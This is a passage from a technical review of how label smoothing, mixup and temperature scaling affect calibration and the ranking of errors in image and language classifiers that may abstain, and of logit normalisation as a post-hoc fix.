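Smoothing pushes the likelier answer down more than twice as hard as the riskier one. A good ranking needs the reverse.

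The table also shows that, at this point in training, smoothing weakens the correction that would put the two answers in the right order, but doesn't reverse it. Under cross-entropy, the likelier answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.15 and the riskier answer's falls at a rate of 0.40, so they move apart at 0.55. With smoothing, they move apart at 0.495, which is 10% slower, and that reduction equals α. Stronger smoothing weakens the correction more.

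Xia and colleagues focus on the largest logit because it dominates the softmax, especially for the confident answers that a system rejects last. But the MSP also depends on the other logits, and including them increases the imbalance. If the riskier answer has one serious rival with a true probability of 0.55, smoothing pushes the rival down by 0.0549 and the predicted class by only 0.0399, widening the gap between them by 0.015 compared with cross-entropy. If the likelier answer has a single rival with a true probability of 0.05, smoothing narrows the gap by 0.09.

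### The same push with one-hot labels

A network never sees true probabilities during training. It usually gets one label per image, and that label names one class. Xia and colleagues repeat the calculation for this case. The extra push on the largest logit is

α − α/K, if the prediction matches the label

−α/K, if it doesn't

With α = 0.1 and K = 1000, the push is 0.0999 for a right prediction and −0.0001 for a wrong one. So smoothing holds down the largest logit when the network is right and barely changes it when the network is wrong. The earlier figures are averages of these two values. If the label agrees with the prediction 95% of the time, the average push is 0.95 × 0.0999 − 0.05 × 0.0001, or 0.0949.

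The mechanism stops working if a network predicts every training label correctly, because each largest logit then receives the same extra push of 0.0999, and smoothing no longer treats answers that are likely to be correct differently from those that are unlikely to be. The imbalance must therefore arise while the network still gets some training examples wrong. This is consistent with the weaker effect on the bank and shopping tables, which Xia and colleagues attribute to those data being easier to fit.

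### Checks on trained networks

Gradients describe what happens during training, so Xia and colleagues looked for effects of the imbalance in trained models. They compared correct and wrong predictions with about the same MSP. Such predictions can have different largest logits because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same MSP, 0.67, as logits of 5, 4 and 3.

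If smoothing holds down the largest logit more on answers that are likely to be correct, wrong answers should have higher largest logits than correct answers with the same MSP. The smoothed ResNet-50 showed this pattern on images it hadn't seen in training. In the ResNet-50 trained with ordinary cross-entropy, wrong and correct answers had similar largest logits. The smoothed DenseNet on CIFAR-100 also showed the pattern. The smoothed ViT and street-scene network showed it less clearly, mostly at high MSPs.

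This is good evidence for the mechanism because the prediction is rather specific and doesn't follow from lower confidence in general. It also shows that the largest logit of a smoothed network still carries information about errors that is missing from the MSP, and logit normalisation uses this information. It doesn't measure the damage to the ranking, though, because it compares predictions that the MSP ranks as equal.

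Xia and colleagues also tested the networks on images they had learned less well. They combined their 40,000 ImageNet test images with ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,889 sketches of the same thousand classes. Each network, trained only on ImageNet, then answered only the 10% of the combined set on which it was most confident, or about 9,090 images. The table shows how many of these images were sketches and how many of those sketches the network got wrong.

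| α | ResNet-50: sketches accepted | Wrong | Error rate | ViT-S-16: sketches accepted | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 74 | 6.4% | 559 | 35 | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 296 | 17.8% | 859 | 102 | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 549 | 24.1% | 1,161 | 161 | 13.9% |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 647 | 27.4% | 1,470 | 294 | 20.0% |

Smoothing let more sketches into the most confident tenth, and a larger share of them were wrong. ResNet-50's error rate on accepted sketches nearly tripled at α = 0.1. Its error rate on accepted ImageNet images also rose, but only from 1.2% to 2.3%. Across both kinds of image, its accepted errors rose from 168 without smoothing to 470 at α = 0.1 and 905 at α = 0.3. Yet smoothing lowered the error rate on the combined set when the network answered everything.

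The result agrees with the idea that smoothing lowers confidence in answers on familiar images but not in confident answers on unfamiliar ones. But sketches never appeared in training, so this idea explains the result only if the imbalance carries over from training images to quite different ones. That seems plausible because the same weights produce the logits for both, but the experiment doesn't show how it happens. Sketches also differ from ImageNet images in ways other than how well the network fits them.

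In the street scenes, the network trained with cross-entropy became gradually less certain towards the edges of objects. The network trained with label smoothing was highly confident over large areas and became uncertain only close to an edge. It sometimes put the edge in the wrong place, and was then confident about pixels it had misclassified. The imbalance should show near edges, where errors are more likely because the boundary is hard to see and annotators draw it imprecisely.

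However, smoothing can't explain every confident error. In another scene, both networks were confident in their errors on a median strip. The strip's texture changed where they made these errors, and Xia and colleagues suspect that the true label was doubtful.

### What the gradient argument leaves open

The main derivation assumes that the loss on the training set is close to the loss over the whole data distribution. This may not hold, because a large network can memorise individual labels. The one-hot version doesn't need this assumption and leads to a similar conclusion, but it concerns predictions on training images, whose labels the network has already seen. Xia and colleagues infer that the effect carries over to new images because their test results on new images matched the prediction.

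The argument also covers only the gradients on the logits, but training changes weights that all the images share. Pushing down the wolf logit for one clear picture of a wolf will affect other pictures that the network classifies as wolves, including any that are actually huskies. We cannot tell from the algebra for a single image whether this spreads the imbalance or evens it out.

The argument also doesn't predict how much smoothing will hurt. At α = 0.1 the force separating the two example images is only a tenth weaker, yet ResNet-50 made nearly three times as many errors in its most confident tenth as it did without smoothing. The extra push is proportional to α, but successive increases of 0.1 in α added 302, 304 and then 131 accepted errors for ResNet-50, and 135, 97 and then 191 for the ViT. So the argument explains why smoothing hurts and why more smoothing usually hurts more, but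 an engineer would still have to measure how much it hurts a particular model.

One test is to reverse the effect of label smoothing by making α negative, which should hold down the largest logit less on likely answers than on unlikely ones. Wei and colleagues had proposed negative smoothing in 2022 for training on data with wrong labels. Xia and colleagues tried it but could not get training to run stably, so the test gave no evidence either way. They think the cause is that no set of probabilities can match the targets. With α = −0.1 and a thousand classes, the target is 1.0999 for the correct class and −0.0001 for every other class, so the network can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by driving the probabilities of the wrong classes towards zero.

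Label smoothing may also damage the ranking in a second way. Beck and colleagues point out that with ordinary cross-entropy, a linear classifier that can separate its training data keeps increasing its logits without limit. With smoothing, each example has a best logit, and training pulls the example's logit back if it goes past that value. For two classes and α = 0.1, the best logit is about 2.9. The logits then cluster around this value, so very easy examples can't get far ahead of moderately easy ones.

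A system with a strict error limit depends on that part of the ranking. Clustering might therefore help explain why smoothed networks do so badly at low coverage, even once they predict their training labels correctly, but Beck and colleagues studied accuracy and the direction of the weights, not abstention. In their Gaussian case the logits also cluster, yet a smoothed classifier can still rank its answers perfectly, so clustering would have to combine with an uneven fit to harm the ranking.

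### Smoothing as a penalty on the correct class

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, reach a related conclusion by following the logit of the correct class instead of the largest logit. For one example with a one-hot label, they show that smoothing adds this to the cross-entropy:

α(z_correct − average of all K logits)

In the three-class example, the average logit is 1. The extra term is 0.1 if the first class is correct, which raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.51, and −0.1 if the third is correct, which lowers it from 2.41 to 2.31. With mixup or CutMix, a blended image has two correct classes, so a weighted average of their logits replaces z_correct.

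Zhou and colleagues then split the term according to whether the other classes have lower or higher logits than the correct one:

regularising term: (α/K) Σ (z_correct − zₘ), over classes with lower logits

error-amplifying term: (α/K) Σ (z_correct − zₙ), over classes with higher logits

The error-amplifying term is zero when the prediction is right, because no class has a higher logit than the correct one. If the prediction is wrong, the term is negative, and it becomes more negative as the wrong class's logit rises further above the correct one's. Zhou and colleagues conclude that smoothing makes the network reinforce its wrong predictions.

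That overstates the effect, because the ordinary cross-entropy term still applies and is much stronger than the smoothing term. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.8 to a wrong class and 0.15 to the correct one. Under cross-entropy alone, the gap between their logits closes at a rate of 0.85 + 0.8 = 1.65. With label smoothing at α = 0.1 and a thousand classes, it closes at 0.7501 + 0.7999 = 1.55. The network still corrects its mistake, but about 6% more slowly. This agrees with Xia and colleagues, as it must, since both papers analyse the same gradient.

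The split into a regularising term and an error-amplifying term is also less informative than those names suggest. If one wrong class ranks above the correct class and 998 rank below it, the regularising term pushes the correct logit down by 0.0998, and the error-amplifying term by only 0.0001. Most of the harmful pressure on the correct class therefore comes from the regularising term. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that when the prediction is wrong, the regularising term lowers the correct logit but doesn't penalise the largest one.

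They tested the two terms by training DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet without mixup or CutMix.

| Added to cross-entropy | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.21% |
| Full smoothing term | 75.91% |
| Regularising term only | 75.98% |
| Error-amplifying term only | 73.63% |

They read this as showing that the whole gain from smoothing comes from the regularising term. The error-amplifying term alone did lower accuracy. But in this experiment they divided each sum by the number of classes in it, not by all K classes. With one wrong class on top, that makes the error-amplifying term a thousand times stronger than in ordinary smoothing. The regularising term alone beat full smoothing by just 0.07 points, while in repeated runs accuracy with smoothing had a standard deviation of 0.16. And the table is about accuracy, so it can't show which term harms the ranking of errors.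 (MaxSup itself, their replacement loss, penalises the largest logit whether or not it belongs to the correct class.)

Zhou and colleagues also measured how smoothing changes a network's features, the numbers from which its last layer computes the logits. In a ResNet-50, smoothing reduced the spread of features within a class from 0.331 to 0.254 on new images. When they trained only a new last layer for CIFAR-10 on the fixed features, accuracy was 74.6% with features from the smoothed network and 81.4% with features from the one trained without smoothing. Smoothing had evidently removed details useful for telling other objects apart. It may also have removed some of the difference between typical and borderline members of a class, which would make errors harder to spot, but these measurements don't test that.

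### Uncertainty that matches human disagreement

Smoothing also treats all wrong classes alike. A label for a picture of a car gives "truck" the same small probability as "frog". Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li (2025), in *Label Smoothing++*, argue that this erases what a network could learn about similar classes. They found that learning the probabilities for the wrong classes raised accuracy, but their results don't cover the ranking of errors.

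Smoothing also gives an obvious example and a doubtful one the same uncertainty. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, examined the consequences for a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 3,113 items had judgements from 100 people, so Kohli knew which items were ambiguous. A typical split might be 62, 25 and 13.

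Kohli fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the majority label, on smoothed versions of that label, and on the full distribution of the 100 judgements. The main measure was the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and the entropy of the annotators' judgements, which is high if the model is uncertain about the items on which people disagree.

| Training label | Correlation |
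|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.05 | 0.489 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.1 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.2 | 0.483 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.460 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.446 |
| All 100 judgements | 0.643 |

These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about 0.02. Smoothing made practically no difference up to α = 0.2, and the correlation was a little lower at 0.3 and 0.5. Training on the real judgements raised the correlation far more than any amount of smoothing changed it. The same gap appeared with RoBERTa, another language model.

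Kohli's finding that the order hardly changes and the damage on ImageNet, where an α of 0.1 was enough to ruin the ranking at low coverage, can both be true because they rest on different measures. Xia and colleagues test whether a model is less confident when it is wrong, while Kohli's correlation compares two amounts of uncertainty and doesn't take into account whether the answer is right. Kohli describes the result as consistent with the analysis by Xia and colleagues, but that analysis finds that the order gets worse.

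Suppose all 100 people judge that one sentence follows from another, but the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.98. The people agree completely and the model is almost certain, so both entropies are low and the item counts in the model's favour. A confident wrong answer like this is the worst kind of error for a system that may abstain. A model could make more such errors after smoothing without any drop in Kohli's correlation.

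The correlation also covers all 467 test items, whereas the damage on ImageNet was greatest among the most confident answers. Kohli's model had three classes instead of a thousand, and it had already learned the task before the smoothing began. The experiment is good evidence that smoothing doesn't teach a model which cases people find ambiguous. To find out whether smoothing also hid this model's errors, someone would have to plot its risk-coverage curve.

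## The view that softer labels make confidence more trustworthy

Label smoothing is well regarded largely because it is credited with improving calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a calibrated model gives a hundred answers with a confidence of 0.8, about eighty of them will be right, so a doctor can read 0.8 as an 80% chance that an answer is correct. Supporters of softer labels blame overconfidence on one-hot labels, which put all the probability on one class even when the picture is blurred. A network that fits such labels gives nearly full confidence to almost every answer. Labels that leave some probability for other classes should therefore, they argue, lead to confidence that people can trust.

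### How networks become overconfident

Chuan Guo and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that a network can keep gaining accuracy on new images while its probabilities for those images get worse.

Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the cross-entropy loss by enlarging the logits. For example, doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 cuts the loss on a correct answer from 0.41 to 0.14. The prediction stays the same, but the maximum softmax probability (MSP) rises from 0.67 to 0.87. The network is right less often on new images, so the extra confidence is excessive there.

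Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, tracked this process in VGG-16, a convolutional network, as it trained on CIFAR-100. The network was underconfident early in training, but its confidence kept rising after its accuracy levelled off.

Guo and colleagues proposed a correction after training, temperature scaling. Others tried to prevent the overconfidence in the first place. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton reported in 2019 that label smoothing lowered the ECE of image classifiers and of a translation model. In the same year Thulasidasan and colleagues made a similar case for mixup, which trains the network on blends of two examples:

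blended image = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

blended label = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The program draws a new λ for each blend. When the strength setting for this draw is near zero, almost every blend is close to one of its two originals, and when it is 1, all values of λ are equally likely. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 with a smoothing strength of 0.1.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
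|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 95.12% | 0.023 | 78.28% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, strength 0.4 or 0.5 | 96.16% | 0.019 | 79.57% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, strength 1 | 96.04% | 0.100 | 79.54% | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing | 95.51% | 0.089 | 79.08% | 0.066 |

All three ways of softening the labels raised accuracy, but only moderate mixup improved calibration. Thulasidasan and colleagues explain that strong mixup made the network underconfident, and smoothing probably did the same here. But in their other comparisons, including ImageNet, smoothing generally lowered the calibration error. The benefit to calibration therefore depends on how overconfident the network would have been without softened labels.

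They also tested whether the calibration benefit came from the soft labels or only from the extra variety of images. When they blended the images but gave each blend the one-hot label of the nearer original, the benefit disappeared, which is good evidence that soft labels reduce overconfidence.

Thulasidasan and colleagues wanted a network to indicate when it was likely to be wrong, so that a person or a slower classifier could take over. But they didn't measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC they reported, which rose from 0.81 to 0.83 with mixup, was for distinguishing images of known classes from images of classes the network had never seen.

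### Soft labels from people

By 2026 some researchers had turned from formulas to human judgement. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, recruited 480 people to label images of digits. About six annotators judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. Some images came from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Others came from Ambiguous-MNIST, for which a program had blended pairs of digits and another model had supplied the labels.

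Asking several people also corrects wrong labels, and that alone could improve a network. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of training label: the original one, the annotators' majority choice, and the full spread of their answers. They tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST digits the annotators had disagreed about. It matched the original label 72.5% of the time after training on original labels, 69.8% after training on majority labels, and 73.7% after training on the full spread. They conclude that the larger benefit of training on the spread is better calibration on difficult images.

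Pavlovic and colleagues measure calibration mainly by the distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' answers. Like Kohli's correlation, this measure doesn't show whether the model's wrong answers rank below its right ones. For about a third of the blended digits, the annotators' majority choice differed from the label the model supplied, so a soft label from an algorithm may describe an ambiguity that people don't see. Pavlovic and colleagues acknowledge that such labels can harm the ranking of uncertainty.

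Valdenegro-Toro (2026) lists soft labels and mixup among the methods for calibration in his university lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, but warns that a classifier can "cheat" by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Such a classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

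### Calibration without ranking

The stock predictor with 95% accuracy is such a classifier, and its AUROC is only 0.5. The other predictor, with 40% accuracy, is badly calibrated but has an AUROC of 1.

Galil and colleagues point out that two other common measures, for which lower is better, also favour the first predictor. Its cross-entropy is 0.23, against 0.93 for the second. Its Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, is 0.096, against 0.54. Unlike ECE, these are proper scores, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. A proper score combines two qualities, which statisticians can separate.

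The separation is easiest to see if the only question is whether an answer is right. Let s be the confidence, let e be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let q(s) be the share of right answers among those with confidence s. The Brier score for this yes-or-no question is the average of (s − (1 − e))², and it splits exactly into two parts:

calibration loss = average of (s − q(s))²

refinement loss = average of q(s)(1 − q(s))

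Calibration loss measures how far the stated confidence is from the observed accuracy. Refinement loss measures how thoroughly right and wrong answers are mixed at each level of confidence. The stock predictors have opposite faults:

| | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time, always says 0.95 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Right 40% of the time, says 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

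The second predictor is easy to repair. Replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 brings its total loss to zero without changing any prediction. No such replacement can help the first predictor, because all its answers have the same score and would still share one score after the replacement.

Some of the refinement loss is unavoidable. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to two equally common kinds of image, but its chance of being right is 0.95 on one kind and 0.65 on the other. The model is perfectly calibrated at 0.8, since that is the average of the two chances, and its refinement loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Of this, 0.1375 would remain even if the model gave each kind its true probability. The other 0.0225, which statisticians call grouping loss, comes from giving both kinds the same score. A system that abstains below a threshold can't accept the safer kind and reject the riskier one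 if both score 0.8.

Low refinement loss isn't enough for a good ranking either. If the second stock predictor gave a confidence of 0.4 when right and 0.6 when wrong, its refinement loss would still be zero, but a threshold between the two would accept all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Supporters of calibration are right that perfect calibration rules this out, because answers with higher confidence must then be right more often. But a calibrated model can still give nearly the same confidence to answers that differ greatly in their true chance of being right.

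### Testing the calibration methods on errors

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) examined whether methods that improve calibration also help to detect errors. They tested temperature scaling and five changes to training: label smoothing, mixup, focal loss, CS-KD and an L1 penalty. Focal loss gives less weight to examples on which the network is already confident. CS-KD penalises differences between the predictions for images of the same class. The L1 penalty discourages large logits.

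They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, and used the MSP as the confidence score. The methods improved calibration. For example, the ECE of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.041 to 0.030 with mixup and to 0.016 with focal loss. The next table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones on CIFAR-10, multiplied by 100.

| Training | ResNet-110 | WideResNet | DenseNet | ConvMixer |
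|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.76 | 93.24 | 92.87 | 92.02 |
| Focal loss | 90.70 | 91.86 | 92.31 | 91.32 |
| Mixup | 86.93 | 91.18 | 91.17 | 90.25 |
| L1 penalty | 87.19 | 91.08 | 91.40 | 88.35 |
| CS-KD | 85.89 | 88.13 | 88.02 | 88.02 |
| Label smoothing | 81.89 | 85.30 | 84.45 | 86.01 |

None of the five methods beat ordinary training on any of the four networks, and label smoothing did worst on all of them. A random ResNet-110 error had about a 9% chance of getting higher confidence than a random correct answer with ordinary training, and an 18% chance with label smoothing. The same network's AURC, where lower is better, rose from 0.010 to 0.015 with mixup and to 0.025 with label smoothing.

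The damage was uneven across the confidence ranking. Zhu and colleagues also set the threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers and measured the share of errors that passed it. For ResNet-110, this was 45% with ordinary training, 45% with smoothing and 41% with mixup. Mixup let through slightly fewer errors than ordinary training on all four networks, so a system that abstains only on its least confident answers would have lost nothing by using it. The harm must therefore lie among the more confident answers, where Xia and colleagues also found it for smoothing on ImageNet.

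On CIFAR-100 the drops were smaller. Smoothing lowered AUROC by 2.2 points on ResNet-110 and by about 1 point on WideResNet and DenseNet, while mixup lowered it by 0.2 to 1 point on these networks. Mixup improved the AURC of three of the four networks. On two of those three, the excess AURC got worse, so the improvement came from fewer errors and not from ranking them better. On the third, ConvMixer, the AURC fell clearly, from 0.077 to 0.071, but the excess AURC fell only from 0.041 to 0.039, which is less than the variation between runs.

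*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a longer study by the same group, repeated the main comparisons and reached the same conclusion. The pattern was similar on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, mixup raised the accuracy of a WideResNet from 95.9% to 96.7% but lowered its AUROC from 93.1 to 90.8. Mixup also improved calibration in these experiments, so an engineer who checked only accuracy and ECE would probably have missed the harm and kept it.

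However, calibration can improve a lot while the ranking of errors hardly changes. With focal loss on CIFAR-100, the ECE of ResNet-110 fell from 0.150 to 0.057 and that of DenseNet from 0.080 to 0.014, while their AUROCs fell by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

### Why lower confidence can hide errors

Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to a difference between what calibration and error detection require. If a classifier is well calibrated, one in five of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be wrong. Error detection would work best if right and wrong answers never had the same confidence. The methods they tested reduce overconfidence by penalising high confidence on all examples. They think this risks "erasing important information about the hardness of samples", so that a clear picture and an ambiguous one could end up with similar scores.

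In the 2024 study, Zhu and colleagues describe this as a rise in grouping loss. They took the answers ResNet-110 gave with 0.95 confidence, with and without smoothing, and compared how densely the right and wrong ones clustered. This evidence is only indirect, because grouping loss depends on the true probability for each image, which nobody knows, and even a flawless model should be wrong on one in twenty of its answers at 0.95.

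Zhu and colleagues have more direct evidence that confidence fell where it should have stayed high. Smoothing and mixup clearly lowered the average confidence of correct answers during training, and in the finished network, the confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlapped more with smoothing. They also report that the ECE of correct answers alone got worse. This result means less than it seems to, because correct answers are 100% accurate by definition, so any doubt about them counts as calibration error, even when the picture is ambiguous and the doubt is justified.

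A general fall in confidence can't fully explain the harm, since a lower threshold would make up for it. The penalty must therefore lower some scores more than others, in a way that makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Xia and colleagues show through a gradient analysis that label smoothing holds down the largest logit most when the answer is likely to be right. Zhu and colleagues offer no such derivation for mixup, so we know more about the size of its harm than about the cause.

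They also think good calibration and good ranking are compatible. A model that gave the true probabilities would have both, and their own training method improved both in most of their experiments.

### Temperature scaling and the order of answers

Temperature scaling allows a simpler test of the calibration view, because it changes a network's confidence without retraining it. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature:

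pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

An engineer fits the temperature T by choosing the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled cases kept out of training. A value above 1 softens the probabilities, which suits an overconfident network, while a value below 1 sharpens them. The largest logit stays the largest, so accuracy can't change.

One might expect the order of the answers to stay the same as well. With two classes it does, because the MSP then depends only on the gap between two logits, and dividing by T shrinks or stretches all such gaps in proportion. With more classes, the MSP depends on the gap to every rival. If dⱼ is the gap between the largest logit and that of rival j, then

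MSP = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T))

Lowering the temperature T makes distant rivals count for less, so the closest ones dominate the sum. For example, in a task with eleven classes, the top class might have a probability of 0.50 on one image, with one rival at 0.49 and the other nine classes sharing the remaining 0.01. On another image, the top class might have 0.45 and the ten rivals 0.055 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and then rescales them to add up to 1.

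| | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One close rival | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Ten weak rivals | 0.45 | 0.87 |

The first answer ranks higher at T = 1, and the second ranks far higher at T = 0.5. If the model's original probabilities are the true ones, the first answer is more likely to be right, and the original order is better under Chow's rule. If the model spreads too much probability over unlikely classes, the sharper probabilities at T = 0.5 may be closer to the true ones.

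The published results on temperature scaling seem to conflict. Galil and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of their 523 ImageNet models on 5,000 images and tested it on the other 45,000. AUROC rose for most models. Those that had ranked their errors badly gained the most and closed much of the gap with the better ones. Zhu and colleagues concluded the opposite, and their 2024 study gives the figures, again as AUROC multiplied by 100.

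| Network and data | No scaling | T fitted on validation data | T fitted on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.76 | 89.15 | 90.88 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.24 | 92.30 | 93.47 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.87 | 91.05 | 93.11 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 85.00 | 84.66 | 85.01 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 87.75 | 87.55 | 87.77 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 86.46 | 85.82 | 86.48 |

Fitting the temperature in the normal way made the ranking worse in all six cases. Even choosing it with the test data, which no one can do in practice, improved the ranking by at most 0.24 points.

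The most likely explanation is that the two groups scaled in different directions. Galil and colleagues noticed that the models whose AUROC improved had mostly received a temperature below 1, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. The CIFAR networks were trained on ordinary one-hot labels and were overconfident, so they would have needed a temperature above 1. Many public ImageNet models were trained with label smoothing or mixup, which can leave a network underconfident. For those models, a temperature below 1 may undo part of the soft labels' effect. None of these studies tested this directly by fitting temperatures to the same networks with and without soft labels and comparing the AUROCs.

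Calibration is a poor guide to which models will benefit from temperature scaling. Galil and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's temperature and the change in its ECE, and scaling made the ECE of some models worse. That can happen because the fit minimises cross-entropy, not ECE. A model's ranking and its calibration can each improve without the other, so an engineer has to check them separately.

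Rabanser and Papernot addressed the disagreement in 2025 by training a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and measuring how far each fell short of a perfect ordering of its own answers. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of all three, but the distance to the perfect ordering stayed about the same. This is compatible with the survey of ImageNet models, because AUROC can rise slightly in most models while nearly all of the distance to a perfect ordering remains. The two studies also used different data and differently trained networks, so the size of the benefit in one is weak evidence of its size in the other.

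Some other calibration methods apply an increasing function to the MSP, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value, so the answers in that interval become tied. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for systems that abstain, because the choice among tied answers is then effectively random.

Temperature scaling can change how two answers rank by maximum softmax probability (MSP) only if the gaps between their logits differ. Answers with the same gaps get the same MSP at every temperature, even if their largest logits differ. Temperature scaling therefore can't use the extra information about errors that Xia and colleagues found in the largest logits of smoothed networks.

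## The view that the ranking can be repaired after training

A system that abstains can replace the MSP with another function of the logits without changing the network, and Cattelan and Silva argue for doing so. They agree that many accurate classifiers rank their errors badly, but they attribute this to the score. They advise keeping the most accurate model and repairing its score with a small set of labelled images, which takes far less computation than training again.

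The idea has since become fairly standard. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), which studies a different family of confidence scores, accepts from earlier evaluations that the remaining weaknesses of the MSP "can often be fixed post hoc" (after training).

### Logit normalisation step by step

Suppose a network gives an input the logits z₁ to z_K. The method first centres them by subtracting their mean μ. It then divides them by their p-norm, which measures their overall size:

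‖z − μ‖ₚ = (Σₖ |zₖ − μ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

For p = 2 this is the ordinary length of a vector. The largest of the resulting numbers becomes the confidence score:

score = maxₖ (zₖ − μ) / ‖z − μ‖ₚ

For example, logits of 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 2, so the centred logits are 4, 0, −1, −1 and −2. With p = 2 their norm is √22, or 4.69, and the score is 4/4.69 = 0.85. Logits of 6, 5, 0, 0 and −1 also have a mean of 2, but the second-largest logit is close to the largest, and the score is 0.62.

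Doubling every logit also doubles the norm, so the score stays the same. The score depends on how far the largest logit stands out from the others, relative to their size. A higher p gives the small logits less weight in the norm. If p is extremely high, nearly every answer gets a score close to 1, so the best p is an intermediate value.

To find it, the engineer tries a few values, such as the whole numbers up to 10, on labelled images that the network wasn't trained on, and keeps the one with the lowest AURC. If that value doesn't meaningfully improve on the MSP, the system goes back to the MSP. As with temperature scaling, the predictions and the accuracy stay the same.

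The method still works with only a model's softmax probabilities, because the logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus a constant shared by all classes, and centring the logarithms removes that constant.

The method doesn't work for a classifier with only two classes, though. Two centred logits are always a number and its negative, such as 3 and −3, so the score is 2^(−1/p) for every input. A classifier that labels scans "tumour" or "no tumour" would give every scan the same score, so its users would have to go back to the MSP.

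### Results on 84 models

Cattelan and Silva tested the method on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Most came from torchvision, and the rest were timm models, mainly ones that Galil and colleagues highlighted in their survey. They tuned each score on 5,000 images, tested it on the other 45,000, and repeated this for ten random splits.

The table gives the normalised AURC (lower is better) for EfficientNet-V2-XL, the worst model in the survey, and for VGG16, an older and less accurate network. The last column is the average improvement over the MSP across all 84 models, counting any improvement of 0.01 or less as zero.

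| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 | – |
| MSP, temperature fitted by cross-entropy | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
| MSP, temperature fitted by AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.055 |
| Largest logit, not normalised | 0.768 | 0.338 | 0 |
| Logit normalisation | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.069 |

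Logit normalisation cut the normalised AURC of EfficientNet-V2-XL by 62%. The model's AUROC rose from 0.77, the bottom of the range in the survey, to 0.87, near the top. Before this change, the model could not keep its error rate to 2% at any coverage. With the new score, it could do so while answering 55.3% of the images. ViT-B/32-SAM, the less accurate model that had beaten it at low coverage, reaches only 36.2% coverage at that error rate. EfficientNet-V2-XL was right on 85.6% of the images in these tests, so a perfect ordering would have allowed a coverage of about 87%.

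The improvement exceeded 0.01 for 58 of the 84 models. For the other 26, including VGG16, nothing that Cattelan and Silva tried was noticeably better than the MSP, and logit normalisation sometimes made the ranking worse. So the method needs the option of going back to the MSP.

Ordinary temperature scaling also gives much of the benefit if the engineer chooses the temperature by AURC. Choosing it by cross-entropy, as is usual, leaves most of EfficientNet-V2-XL's ranking problem unfixed.

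The repaired score is not a probability. Putting the normalised logits through a softmax gives numbers that look like probabilities, but their average ECE was 0.108, compared with 0.131 for the MSP and 0.030 for temperature scaling in its usual form. A hospital that wants to show doctors the chance that an answer is right would need a separate score.

### Why the method needs labelled images

Logit normalisation needs very little data to tune. It came close to its best possible result with fewer than 500 labelled images on ImageNet, or about one for every two classes, and with fewer than 100 on CIFAR-100. When Cattelan and Silva cut the tuning set from 5,000 images to 500, the average improvement from logit normalisation fell only from 0.069 to 0.067, while the improvement from a temperature fitted by AURC fell from 0.058 to 0.052. Logit normalisation has less room to overfit because it is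 tuned by choosing among a few whole numbers rather than searching through hundreds of temperatures.

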